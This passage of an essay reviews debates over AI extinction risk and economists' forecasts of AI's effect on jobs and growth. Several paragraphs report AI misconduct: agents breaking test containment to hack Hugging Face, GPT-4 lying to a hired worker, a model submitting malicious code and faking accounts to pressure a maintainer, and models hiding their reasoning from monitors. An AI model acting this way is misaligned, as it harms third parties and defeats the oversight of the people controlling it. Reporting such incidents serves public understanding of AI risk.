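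This is a serious objection to most numerical estimates of extinction, including Alexander's. He had made half of it himself by pointing out that the entries on such lists are never equally specific or equally likely. But it counts just as much against low estimates. If nobody can draw up the list, Cowen can't know that extinction is a distant possibility either. That leaves him uncertain, and people can respond to uncertainty in very different ways.

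The mathematician Timothy Gowers drew the opposite lesson from his own ignorance. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He wanted as many people as possible to think about the question because the stakes were so high. He reckoned that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average, a thousandth of the world's population. Cowen could fairly object that the 0.1 is a supposition, but his own grants for alignment research rest on much the same reasoning. He and Gowers disagree less about what to fund than about how much attention the danger deserves.

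Andrew Leigh, an economist in the Australian government, has asked other economists to pay more attention to human extinction. In a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website (2026), he argued that markets and governments probably spend too little on preventing it, because much of the benefit would go to future generations and other countries.

### Mowshowitz on fire, minds and China

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Cowen's essay almost paragraph by paragraph and agreed with much of it. He thinks nearly every technology of the past 10,000 years was worth having, and he would have sided with Cowen about any tool that wasn't intelligent.

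He thought the effects of fire were predictable, at least in outline. An onlooker could have guessed that humans would use it to multiply, spread and dominate other animals. The Greeks told a similar story about Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans fire because humans might use it to displace them. Mowshowitz presented his fear about AI as the same kind of broad prediction. If people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, and someone gives it an ambitious goal, it will probably end up in control, and most of the futures it might choose are bad for humans.

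He was claiming that most of the hundred scenarios are catastrophic once AI passes a certain level, so he didn't think it mattered much whether any one story of doom was far-fetched. Cowen's complaint about elaborate arguments full of concepts from old LessWrong posts therefore didn't apply to this claim.

But Mowshowitz's case also rests partly on counting possibilities. He argued that most possible minds, and most possible arrangements of matter, would contain little that humans value. That is probably true, but companies don't pick minds at random. They train them on human writing and then on human judgements, so the resulting minds are an unusual sample, and nobody knows how unusual. His argument about control is stronger because, like Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, it doesn't depend on where an AI's goal came from.

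On China, he assumed for the sake of argument that humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it instead. He allowed that building it first might then be right, but said people should do it "with heavy hearts" and admit the 50% risk. He also thought that calling a deal with China impossible made one less likely and sped up the race.

His numbers show how much of Cowen's fourth step depends on China. Let *q* be the chance that China goes ahead if America stops, and assume that nobody dies if neither country builds it. Stopping then carries a risk of 0.75*q*, against 0.5 for racing, so racing is safer only if

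0.75*q* > 0.5, which means *q* > 2/3.

Cowen evidently thought *q* was close to 1. Mowshowitz doubted that China could do much more than imitate American work, which looks wrong now that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek build strong models. But the calculation also depends on the gap between 50% and 75%, and Cowen gave no reason to think a Chinese system would be harder to control than an American one. He may have cared more about who would hold power if all went well.

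### Hanson's appeal to the economic record

Robin Hanson, the third George Mason economist in this argument, had been debating alignment researchers for years. Unlike Cowen, he was willing to predict, and he expected AI to follow the pattern of earlier economic growth, in which no small part of the world has suddenly outgrown and exterminated the rest. He argued that people already keep large organisations roughly in line, although an organisation can do far more than any of its members. He said that for an AI to escape control, its owners would also have to miss its early growth, but businesses test their systems well and watch their revenue closely.

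One critic gave "Bing" as an example of a badly tested system. Bing's chatbot, Sydney, fits that description, though Microsoft restrained it within days, as Hanson would have expected. The example doesn't address the case that worries alignment researchers most, in which a system behaves well until its owners can no longer stop it.

### "All they do is talk"

In Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a post on his newsletter, Smith compared a chatbot to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve. People who see the hand assume there is an arm. In the same way, people who have a good conversation with a program assume that it has the rest of human intelligence as well. (LLM stands for large language model.)

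Smith relied on two limits. A language model produced only text, and it ran only when someone typed something. He listed ways in which humanity might die and found that a text-producing program could contribute little to any of them:

- **Nuclear war.** An officer with the launch codes would have to ask Bing whether to fire, and then obey.
- **Robots.** Robots don't act by reading and interpreting paragraphs.
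- **Biological weapons.** A chatbot could teach terrorists only what was already in books or on the web, so a search engine would serve them nearly as well. Its mistakes might even blow them up.
- **Persuasion.** A chatbot might talk people into destroying themselves, but cults and despots do that already. And if a rogue program began by urging people to cut off a leg, everyone would be on guard before it got to anything worse.

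Smith did allow that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do everything people can, might one day kill everyone, but he didn't think language models were AGI or clearly a step towards it. Readers complained that he was attacking a view hardly anyone held, since alignment researchers feared later systems and took ChatGPT as a sign of how quickly they were coming. One reply in Noahpinion's comment section, apparently Smith's own, insisted that language models were "qualitatively different from AGI". If so, better chatbots would still be only chatbots, and his argument would hold as long as both limits did.

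### How talk became action

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back into the text from which the model predicts what to write next. The model produces only text, but when that text is code and a machine runs it, it can delete a file or move money.

So it was wrong to assume that a system that only produces text can only talk. Smith admitted this in early 2026, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. He had missed that code is also a language, and an easier one to learn because a computer can check whether it works. In his defense, he said he would have been right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs", and that coding agents needed technical advances that didn't exist in early 2023. That is fair, but others could see the direction at the time. Mowshowitz noted in his reply to Cowen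 that people were already building tools to turn GPT into an agent.

Smith's other limit, that a model runs only when a person prompts it, is now partly out of date. A person still gives an agent its task, but the agent can then choose its own next steps for hours.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed how far this could go. Even Sharp (2026), a commentator who found the talk of AI doom that September absurd, accepted in *Some of All Fears* that the agents "broke containment during testing".

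Smith had written in 2023 that language models couldn't get into a banking system unless "that's exactly what we build and train them to do". That exception partly applies to the break-in, because OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, but their target was outside the test. The break-in fits his expectation that a rogue system would do something alarming, and put people on guard, before it did anything fatal. OpenAI halted some of its training the following month. The incident shows that language models can act, but it provides little evidence about whether they could kill everyone.

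### What Smith fears instead

As late as December 2025, Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, still wasn't very afraid of superintelligence, and called what it would do "utterly unknowable". He compared people who discuss it to ants of five million years ago wondering what humans would do to their anthills. That is close to Cowen's agnosticism, and like Cowen he preferred pressing on to stagnating. About two months later he wrote that things had got scarier. He attributed some of his gloom to a sick rabbit, but his main reason was the coding agents.

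Smith still doesn't expect an army of robots soon. An AI that wanted to do without people would first need to control the mines, chip factories and robot plants it needs to survive. He also expects a machine clever enough to run all that to prefer peace, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful. This argument is the weakest part of the post. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't care more about people as it gets better at chess, and what holds among humans, who share a long evolutionary history, may not hold for machines.

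Starvation came next on his list. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and AI will soon write most of it. If that software stopped working, whether through sabotage or failure, there might be too few programmers left to repair it. Smith cited an Anthropic experiment in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about it than those who had worked by hand, a result similar to that of the Turkish pupils who practised with GPT Base. He ranked this danger lower because several companies make AI, so people could probably use another system to fix the damage.

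He put biological terrorism at the top. He imagined a terrorist who strips the safeguards from a model close to the best available, has it design a hundred viruses, each ten times as contagious as Covid and fatal in 90% of cases, and then has it hack into automated laboratories to make them. Smith says he is not a biologist and doesn't know whether this is possible. But he cites a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which specialists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. This result undermines another of his 2023 claims, that a chatbot could give terrorists little more help than a search engine, although a written test doesn't measure the ability to grow a virus.

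In this scenario the model does exactly what its user, a murderer, asks, so it is not misaligned. Smith had therefore become more alarmed without adopting the alignment researchers' main reason for alarm. Their influence is clearer in his explanation of why nobody will insist on human supervision. He expects competition to push people out of any work that machines can do more cheaply, including research on viruses, which is the argument about a race applied to laboratories.

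That may be why he has little patience with the dispute over whether there will be an intelligence explosion, which now dominates discussions of AI safety in San Francisco. An intelligence explosion would happen if AI became good enough to improve itself, and each improvement made the next one faster. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on 20 November, Smith (2026) doubts that this is the right dispute to have. Sceptics point to diminishing returns, where each advance takes more resources than the last, but the evaluation group METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. Even without an intelligence explosion, the terrorist in Smith's scenario would need only a model a little better than today's and a laboratory with few people in it.

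### Cowen in 2026, and which claims can be scored

Cowen's view of the race has not changed. According to the summary of his March 2026 Free Press article "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", governments are tempted to put brakes on AI and "our enemies won't". When a friend asked him that August what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much", as he told Free Press readers. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has also been asking people who worry about AI for predictions they could invest on.

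Cowen's claim that radical technological change was coming has held up. He gave no exact date but wrote that it would come "probably pretty soon", while Chomsky and Chiang were arguing that chatbots were less than they seemed. In September 2026 his co-blogger Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quoted Aaronson's judgement that the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, had already begun but was "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Cowen sounds calmer about the economy. He told an audience in New York that AI would change most jobs without causing mass unemployment, Fortune reported. He expects growth to rise only modestly, from about 2% to 2.5% a year, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). If he is right, AI can bring radical change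 without raising growth much.

He has also been right so far that no international agreement to slow AI was within reach. In October 2026 Gowers and the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, could still only wish for a treaty. This doesn't prove that a treaty was impossible, and Mowshowitz would say that influential people who called it hopeless helped to make it so. It is too early to judge Cowen's "Not much". OpenAI's two halts came within weeks of his article but lasted less than a month in total.

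Smith stated flatly that language models only talk, and only when told to. That has proved false, as has his remark that they "can't do physics". In the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids, in 88 hours. His headline claim, that language models would not destroy the human race, had no deadline, so it cannot yet be judged. He now says he meant the chatbots of March 2023. If so, he was right, and so were the readers who told him that nobody had been worried about those chatbots.

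Cowen's third step can't be judged because, like Altman's "lights-out" remark, it includes no probability. With a number, readers could at least have compared his view with Alexander's and seen whether the events of 2026 changed it.

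## Economists' forecasts of jobs and growth

Cowen and several other economists gave numerical forecasts of economic growth, though Cowen never gave a probability of extinction. These forecasts are easier to check than anything he or Smith wrote about the end of the world, because governments publish figures on jobs and output. The most quoted forecast appeared in the same week as the pause letter, whose signatories asked whether to "automate away all the jobs".

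### Three hundred million jobs

On 26 March 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated in the report that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They also thought it could eventually raise annual world output by 7%, or almost $7 trillion.

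Both figures assumed that the technology would live up to its promise, and Goldman's economists were unsure enough to leave them out of their main forecasts. The ten-year period Goldman used starts only when about half of businesses have adopted the technology, which took around 20 years for electric motors and personal computers. SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023), however, gave the impression that AI would automate those jobs within a decade. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% of American workplaces now use AI. Large employers are further ahead, but by Goldman's definition the ten years have not begun.

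The economists started from O*NET, an American database of the work done in more than 900 occupations. They judged that generative AI could take on 13 of its 39 kinds of work activity, such as processing information or scheduling, up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale. They left out jobs that are mostly outdoor or physical. They estimated that AI could do about a quarter of American work, ranging from 46% in office support to 1% in the cleaning and upkeep of buildings and grounds.

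Goldman's forecast depended heavily on how difficult a task it assumed AI could do. It expected American productivity to grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster if AI could handle tasks up to level 4, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. The gain would be 0.3 points if AI stopped at level 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, and 2.9 points if it reached level 6, such as analysing the cost of medical care in every American hospital.

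Goldman's economists also estimated how many jobs AI would replace outright. For illustration, they assumed it would replace any job in which at least half of the work was exposed. On that assumption, AI would assist people in 63% of American jobs, leave 30% unaffected and replace 7%, a figure that hardly any headlines used.

### What exposure measures

In the same month, three researchers at OpenAI and Daniel Rock, of the University of Pennsylvania, published a more detailed measure in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The title is a pun on the name of OpenAI's models and "general-purpose technologies", the economists' term for inventions such as printing and the steam engine. *GPTs are GPTs* found that about 80% of American workers had jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. For 19% of workers, they could affect at least half.

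A task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. Raters sorted tasks into three groups: those a chatbot could speed up by itself (E1), those that would also need extra software built around the model (E2), and those it couldn't speed up that much. The share of a job's tasks that is exposed can then mean three things:

- E1 alone, the cautious measure;
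- E1 + ½ × E2, the middle measure, which produced the 80% and the 19%;
- E1 + E2, the most generous measure.

Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the measure used. Human raters put 3% of workers in jobs with more than half of their tasks exposed on the cautious measure, and 49% on the most generous one. The raters also knew more about language models than about the jobs they were rating. The basic method ignores how important each task is, so barbers came out as fairly exposed.

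A hypothetical accountant has 20 tasks that each take two hours a week. A chatbot alone could speed up 4 of them, such as drafting letters to clients. Another 10, such as filling in a small firm's tax forms, would also need extra software. The other 6, such as calming a client during an audit, would not change. Her job is 20% exposed if only the first 4 tasks count, 45% if the 10 that need extra software count as half, and 70% if those 10 count in full.

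Suppose all 14 exposed tasks now take half as long. The accountant saves 14 hours, or 35% of her week, so most of her working time remains even though her job is "70% exposed". A firm with 100 such accountants could do the same work with 65. But accounting has also become cheaper, and if clients respond by buying about 54% more of it, the firm still needs all 100. The exposure score is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure demand, or whether the firm would rather improve its accounts than cut staff.

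Eloundou and colleagues stated that they did not distinguish between tools that help workers and tools that replace them, and that they did not predict a timetable. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Narayanan, a critic of the pause letter, compares work to a sandwich in which the meat, the core of the work, shrinks while the bun, the time people spend checking and supervising, grows.

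### Krugman: replaceable jobs, slow effects

Paul Krugman, a Nobel prize-winning economist and then a *New York Times* columnist, wrote about the subject within days of ChatGPT's launch. In December, Krugman (2022) thought that "quite a few knowledge jobs may be eminently replaceable", but that total employment would not suffer. American workers had become almost five times as productive since the early post-war years without any lasting rise in unemployment. People often remember him as having said at once that the effects would be slow, but his argument that December was a different one.

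He acknowledged that this was painful. Half a million Americans mined coal in 1948, and most of those jobs disappeared long before the country cut back on coal. Strip mining made miners much more productive, and customers did not buy enough extra coal to keep them all at work.

Krugman (2023), *A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly*, argued on 31 March 2023 that AI would probably take time to change the economy. Computing power had grown rapidly for at least two decades before American productivity took off in the 1990s, and factories had been similarly slow to profit from electricity. "Having a technology isn't enough," he wrote, since people also have to work out what to do with it. According to Taylor (2023), *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT*, he expected ChatGPT and its successors to be "probably an economic story for the 2030s,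 not for the next few years".

Goldman's economists had used the same two precedents five days earlier. The bank and the sceptic agreed about the history and differed mainly in which part of it they emphasised.

Krugman's December prediction about total employment has held up so far, while his prediction about timing has a mixed record. No productivity boom on the scale of the 1990s had clearly arrived by late 2026, but spending on AI is already economically significant. Lichtenberg reports that American investment in AI hardware is running $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of the economy.

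### Acemoglu's multiplication

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low forecast in 2024, in a paper called "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". He estimated the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. His formula has only two terms:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

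For the first term he began with the exposure scores from "GPTs are GPTs", which gave about 20% of tasks. He then allowed for the fact that many tasks would cost more to automate than they would save, and kept 23% of them, leaving about 4.6%. For the second, he took a 27% saving in labour costs from experiments with AI tools. Labour is only a little over half of the cost of a task, so the total saving was about 14.4%. Then

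0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066,

a gain of about 0.66% spread over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Goldman's figure, though for a slightly different measure of productivity, was more than twenty times as large.

The share of tasks explains part of this gap. Using Goldman's 25% instead of 4.6% raises the formula's result to 3.6% over ten years, but Goldman's 1.5 points a year compound to about 16%. The rest comes from the bank's assumptions that people whose jobs AI only partly covers would become much more productive, as employees of early adopters had in previous studies, and that people who lost their jobs would find new ones that were nearly as productive.

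Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's two-term method to newer studies and a wider range of occupations. The more serious objection is to the method itself. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a LessWrong post, argues that he claimed to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but left out its most important channels. Even a modest change, such as making research depend more on computing power and less on people, could double the rate of productivity growth.

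That objection is stronger now than when Acemoglu wrote. The mathematical results of 2026 are research, which an estimate based on cost savings on existing tasks would leave out. But disproving an Erdős conjecture adds almost nothing to output, and nobody knows how quickly more practical research will raise it. Acemoglu's ten-year forecast runs to 2034, so it cannot yet be judged.

### Danish workers who used chatbots

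Forecasts like these assume that savings on tasks turn into changes in pay and employment. Anders Humlum, of the University of Chicago, and Emilie Vestergaard, of the University of Copenhagen, looked for those changes in the records. An early version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, became one of the sceptics' favourite studies in 2025. The latest version is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026).

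Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and customer support staff. Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 people to a survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. Some 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, reporting whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. The researchers then matched the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

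A simple comparison of users and non-users would mislead, because people who take up new tools may have been doing better already. So the researchers compared changes:

effect = (users' pay after − users' pay before) − (non-users' pay after − non-users' pay before).

Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the estimates of its effect on earnings, hours and wages were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even for people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots were no more likely than others to cut jobs or hire fewer people.

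The tools did change how people worked. Of the users who saved time, 85% spent it on other parts of their job. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where employers promoted the tools, and some of these tasks involved checking the AI's output. These changes did not appear in the pay records, which suggests that early on, firms mostly rearrange work instead of removing it.

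### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The study that worried people was *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) at Stanford. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll software company in the United States, and grouped occupations by exposure to AI and workers by age. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, employment had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since generative AI spread. The calculation adjusted for changes at each employer, so that a bad year at one company did not distort the result.

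That was in August 2025. By November Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the relative decline at 16%, and in August 2026, with data to June, they reported a gap of 19%. The last figure comes from a simpler calculation that doesn't adjust for what was happening at each employer, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 13% and 16%. On the simpler measure the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months.

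The 19% is the gap in employment between young people in more exposed work and those in less exposed work, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment among young people in less exposed work had grown by 10%, for example, employment among those in exposed work would have fallen by 11% (0.81 × 1.10 ≈ 0.89). Most of the gap seems to come from companies hiring fewer beginners, not from dismissals. The researchers found no comparable gap for experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

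The researchers call their findings descriptive and have added several warnings, which 冷眸 (2026) sets out for the Chinese business site Huxiu. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, and part of it began before generative AI was in wide use. It is also larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. Once the researchers allow for hiring across each firm, the result depends more heavily on how they set up the calculation.

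### Why the studies seem to disagree

The Danish records end in December 2024 and the American ones run to June 2026, so part of the difference may come from 18 months of improvement in AI. The two sets of records also measure different things. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly followed people who already had jobs, and someone who was never hired has no earnings to track.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, as the Stanford study had found. But they also knew which workplaces had adopted chatbots, which the Stanford payroll data cannot show, and the decline was no steeper at those workplaces than at others. If chatbots were doing beginners' work, early-career employment should have fallen more where they were adopted.

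This counts against the simplest reading of the Stanford result, but it isn't conclusive, because comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't can't reveal an effect that reaches both. A firm that has bought no AI might still stop hiring junior staff because it expects to need fewer, or because its customers now do work themselves that they used to pay it to do.

Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this concern in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), using the government's household survey for June, July and August. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates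 or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

Both American results can be true. A graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop is employed, so Fairlie and Wu would not count her as harmed, although the payroll data would show one fewer young programmer. It may still be a serious loss for her, and three years is too short to know whether she will get back into the profession.

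### The record to November 2026

Confino (2025) reports in *Here's when AI will launch a decade-long cycle of economic growth* that in March 2025 Goldman's economists saw no effect of AI on the main labour statistics. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that by August 2026 they thought the effect was clearly visible in hiring but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". The effect has been worst in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

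American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. The country lost 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Hiring is weak, but layoffs are also low. In early November the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000, the lowest since records began.

How many jobs has AI taken so far? The answer depends on who is counting:

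| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Layoffs that companies announced and blamed on AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 |
| Goldman's model of the net effect in affected industries, June 2026 | about 11,000 jobs a month |
| Workers who told a survey in August 2026 that they had lost a job to AI since 2023 | about 3% |

Goldman's count in the first row averages about 5,000 layoffs a month, while American employers lay off about 1.6 million people a month in total. The count leaves out vacancies that companies decide not to fill, and it may include cuts that had other causes. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, said that whether or not AI replaces a particular job, "the money for those roles" is going to AI. Companies blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October, a swing too large for the technology to explain.

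Three per cent of the 1,250 workers in the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon's survey said they had lost a job to AI. Across the workforce, that would be nearly five million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count, though people often can't know why they lost a job. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that three times as many said AI had helped them win a promotion.

Joseph Briggs, who co-wrote Goldman's 2023 report, estimated in 2025 that AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers, and now puts the figure at up to 9%. In Lichtenberg (2026), *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, he says that firms tend to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in good years but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

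The history is good evidence, but the argument also means that only a recession can test the forecast, however many calm years pass first. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that workers displaced by technology already take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst. That is compatible with the Stanford result, because experienced workers can be less likely to lose a job and still suffer more when they do.

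Dario Amodei, an industry insider as the head of Anthropic, made the boldest of the dated predictions. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Unemployment is 4.0% and there is no sign of this happening yet, but his forecast runs to 2030.

### Two per cent, two and a half, or fifteen

Cowen expects a less dramatic change than Amodei does. He thinks AI will add only about half a percentage point to growth, bringing it to about 2.5% a year, because of what he called "human bottlenecks". On this view, people and institutions will keep adapting at their usual speed even if machines become very clever. According to New Savanna, he expects new jobs in running experiments and gathering data for AI. He also calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a public debt crisis.

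Half a point sounds small, but it adds up:

| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | less than 0.07 points | less than 0.7% |
| Cowen | about 0.5 points | about 5% |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | about 1.5 points | about 16% |

The three forecasters measure slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Cowen set no date, so his forecast cannot yet be judged. Growth so far does not contradict any of their forecasts. Goldman expects the US economy to grow 2.4% in 2027, and world growth averaged 2.9% from 2023 to 2025, a little below its average in the 2010s.

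Some people expect much faster growth. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, made a public bet on whether American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Output growing at 15% a year doubles in about five years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* has five participants. MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Moll and one partner $240,000 against it. At these odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance of fast growth is 60 ÷ (60 + 240) = 20%. Moll doesn't have to think it impossible. If he puts the chance at 5%, his own share, $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, is worth

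0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $40,000 = $7,500

to him on average.

The bet requires output to be 15% above its previous peak, so that a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count, and its population figure includes only human beings, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Acemoglu, Cowen and Goldman all belong on Moll's side, judging by their published numbers, so the bet will not show which of them is right. Even Goldman's scenario with the most powerful AI added only 2.9 percentage points to annual growth. To reach 15%, machines would probably have to do most of the work, including the research that improves them, which is close to the intelligence explosion that Smith thinks people should stop arguing about.

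### Job forecasts and the fear of losing control

Economists mostly left alignment out of their forecasts. In December 2022 Krugman wrote that AI would make society richer "unless Skynet kills us all", a joke about the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, but he didn't discuss the risk further. The exposure studies count a task as exposed only if AI can do it as well as a person, so they don't cover cases where an AI cheats on the task or does something nobody asked for.

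The Danish results suggest that some of the new work consists of checking AI's output, so those jobs exist partly because people can't yet trust the machines. An employer who cuts the checkers to save money also removes the supervision. None of the forecasters pursued this connection, though Smith came close when he predicted that competition would push people out of laboratories.

In 2026, worry about jobs and worry about control seem to have followed separate events, and there is little sign that either strengthened or weakened the other. In March, a podcast discussed why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse, and Briggs says that concern about layoffs hit "a fever pitch" that spring. By October that concern had cooled, and extinction was back in the news. The timing could suggest that worry about jobs had crowded out worry about control, but companies blamed AI for a record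 number of layoffs in May and very few by October, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

MacAskill, at least, connects rapid growth with danger. If he wins his bet with Moll, the $40,000 will go to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks.

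## Investors who warned and investors who dismissed the warnings

Moll and MacAskill bet their own money on how fast AI would make the economy grow. Professional investors make far larger bets on the same question, and in 2023 several of them also told the public how worried to be about AI. An investor's advice, unlike most columnists' advice, raises the question of how much the adviser would gain if people followed it.

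### Ian Hogarth and "God-like AI"

Ian Hogarth, a British investor, had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014. In April 2023, about two weeks after the pause letter made the news, he published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling on companies to slow down the race to what he called "God-like AI". He meant a system that learns on its own, needs no supervision and can transform the world. At a London dinner that February he had asked a leading researcher how far off human-level AI was, and the man replied that it was "possible from now onwards". Hogarth went home and thought about his four-year-old, and his shock turned to anger that a few private companies were making such decisions.

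Hogarth's main evidence was that the computing power used to train the largest systems had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, doubling every four and a half months. He argued that the systems' abilities jump unpredictably as computing power grows, and that the effort to control them had hardly begun. In 2021 he and a colleague had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the main laboratories. They made up about 2% of the staff at DeepMind and 7% at OpenAI.

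He also forecast that models trained in 2024 would use "as much as 100 times" the computing power of the largest models of early 2023. This looks wrong, because a hundredfold increase would take two and a half years even at the pace he had just described, and no developer announced anything close to it in 2024.

Hogarth's remedy was a thought experiment called the Island. Researchers trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure laboratory cut off from outside networks, and governments would outlaw every other attempt. He compared the Island with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run jointly. A system could leave the Island for commercial use only once its makers had proved it safe. Ordinary AI products would face lighter rules, like those for new drugs. The plan has an obvious gap, since nobody knows how to prove that such a system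 is safe, and Cowen would add that China would never agree to it.

Hogarth told readers that he owned a small stake in Anthropic, which he admitted was in the same race as the other developers. He said he would keep investing in start-ups that worked on safety or made narrow tools, but would no longer fund companies that made the race worse. Strict rules for the largest developers could therefore have hurt his Anthropic shares and helped the smaller companies he still planned to back.

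### From the essay to a government institute

Hogarth thought governments would probably take the risk seriously only after a catastrophe. About two months later, the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, with an initial £100 million. It soon took the name Frontier AI Taskforce, became the AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. He had wanted governments to question the laboratories under oath, but the institute tests models that companies agree to share.

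Hogarth's essay had described a safety test in which GPT-4, needing help with a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, told the worker it was trying to hire that it had a vision impairment. In July 2026 the institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful.

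That test ran with an internet connection and with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. Hogarth's Island would have ruled out the internet connection. OpenAI has since cut its frontier training off from the internet, so one part of his proposal is now in place at a private company.

Hogarth also complained that progress on alignment was "mostly cosmetic" because nobody understood what went on behind a chatbot's polite answers. Researchers have since come to rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the institute published in December 2026, reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have more control over what they do write. The paper doesn't measure the chance of extinction, but its findings mean that researchers' best way of seeing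 how models reach their answers is becoming less useful.

### Marc Andreessen's good news

Marc Andreessen, who helped create the first popular web browser and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought the alarm was absurd. Shin (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, reported that he wrote his reply because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. The reply was almost 7,000 words long, according to his firm's own page, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023).

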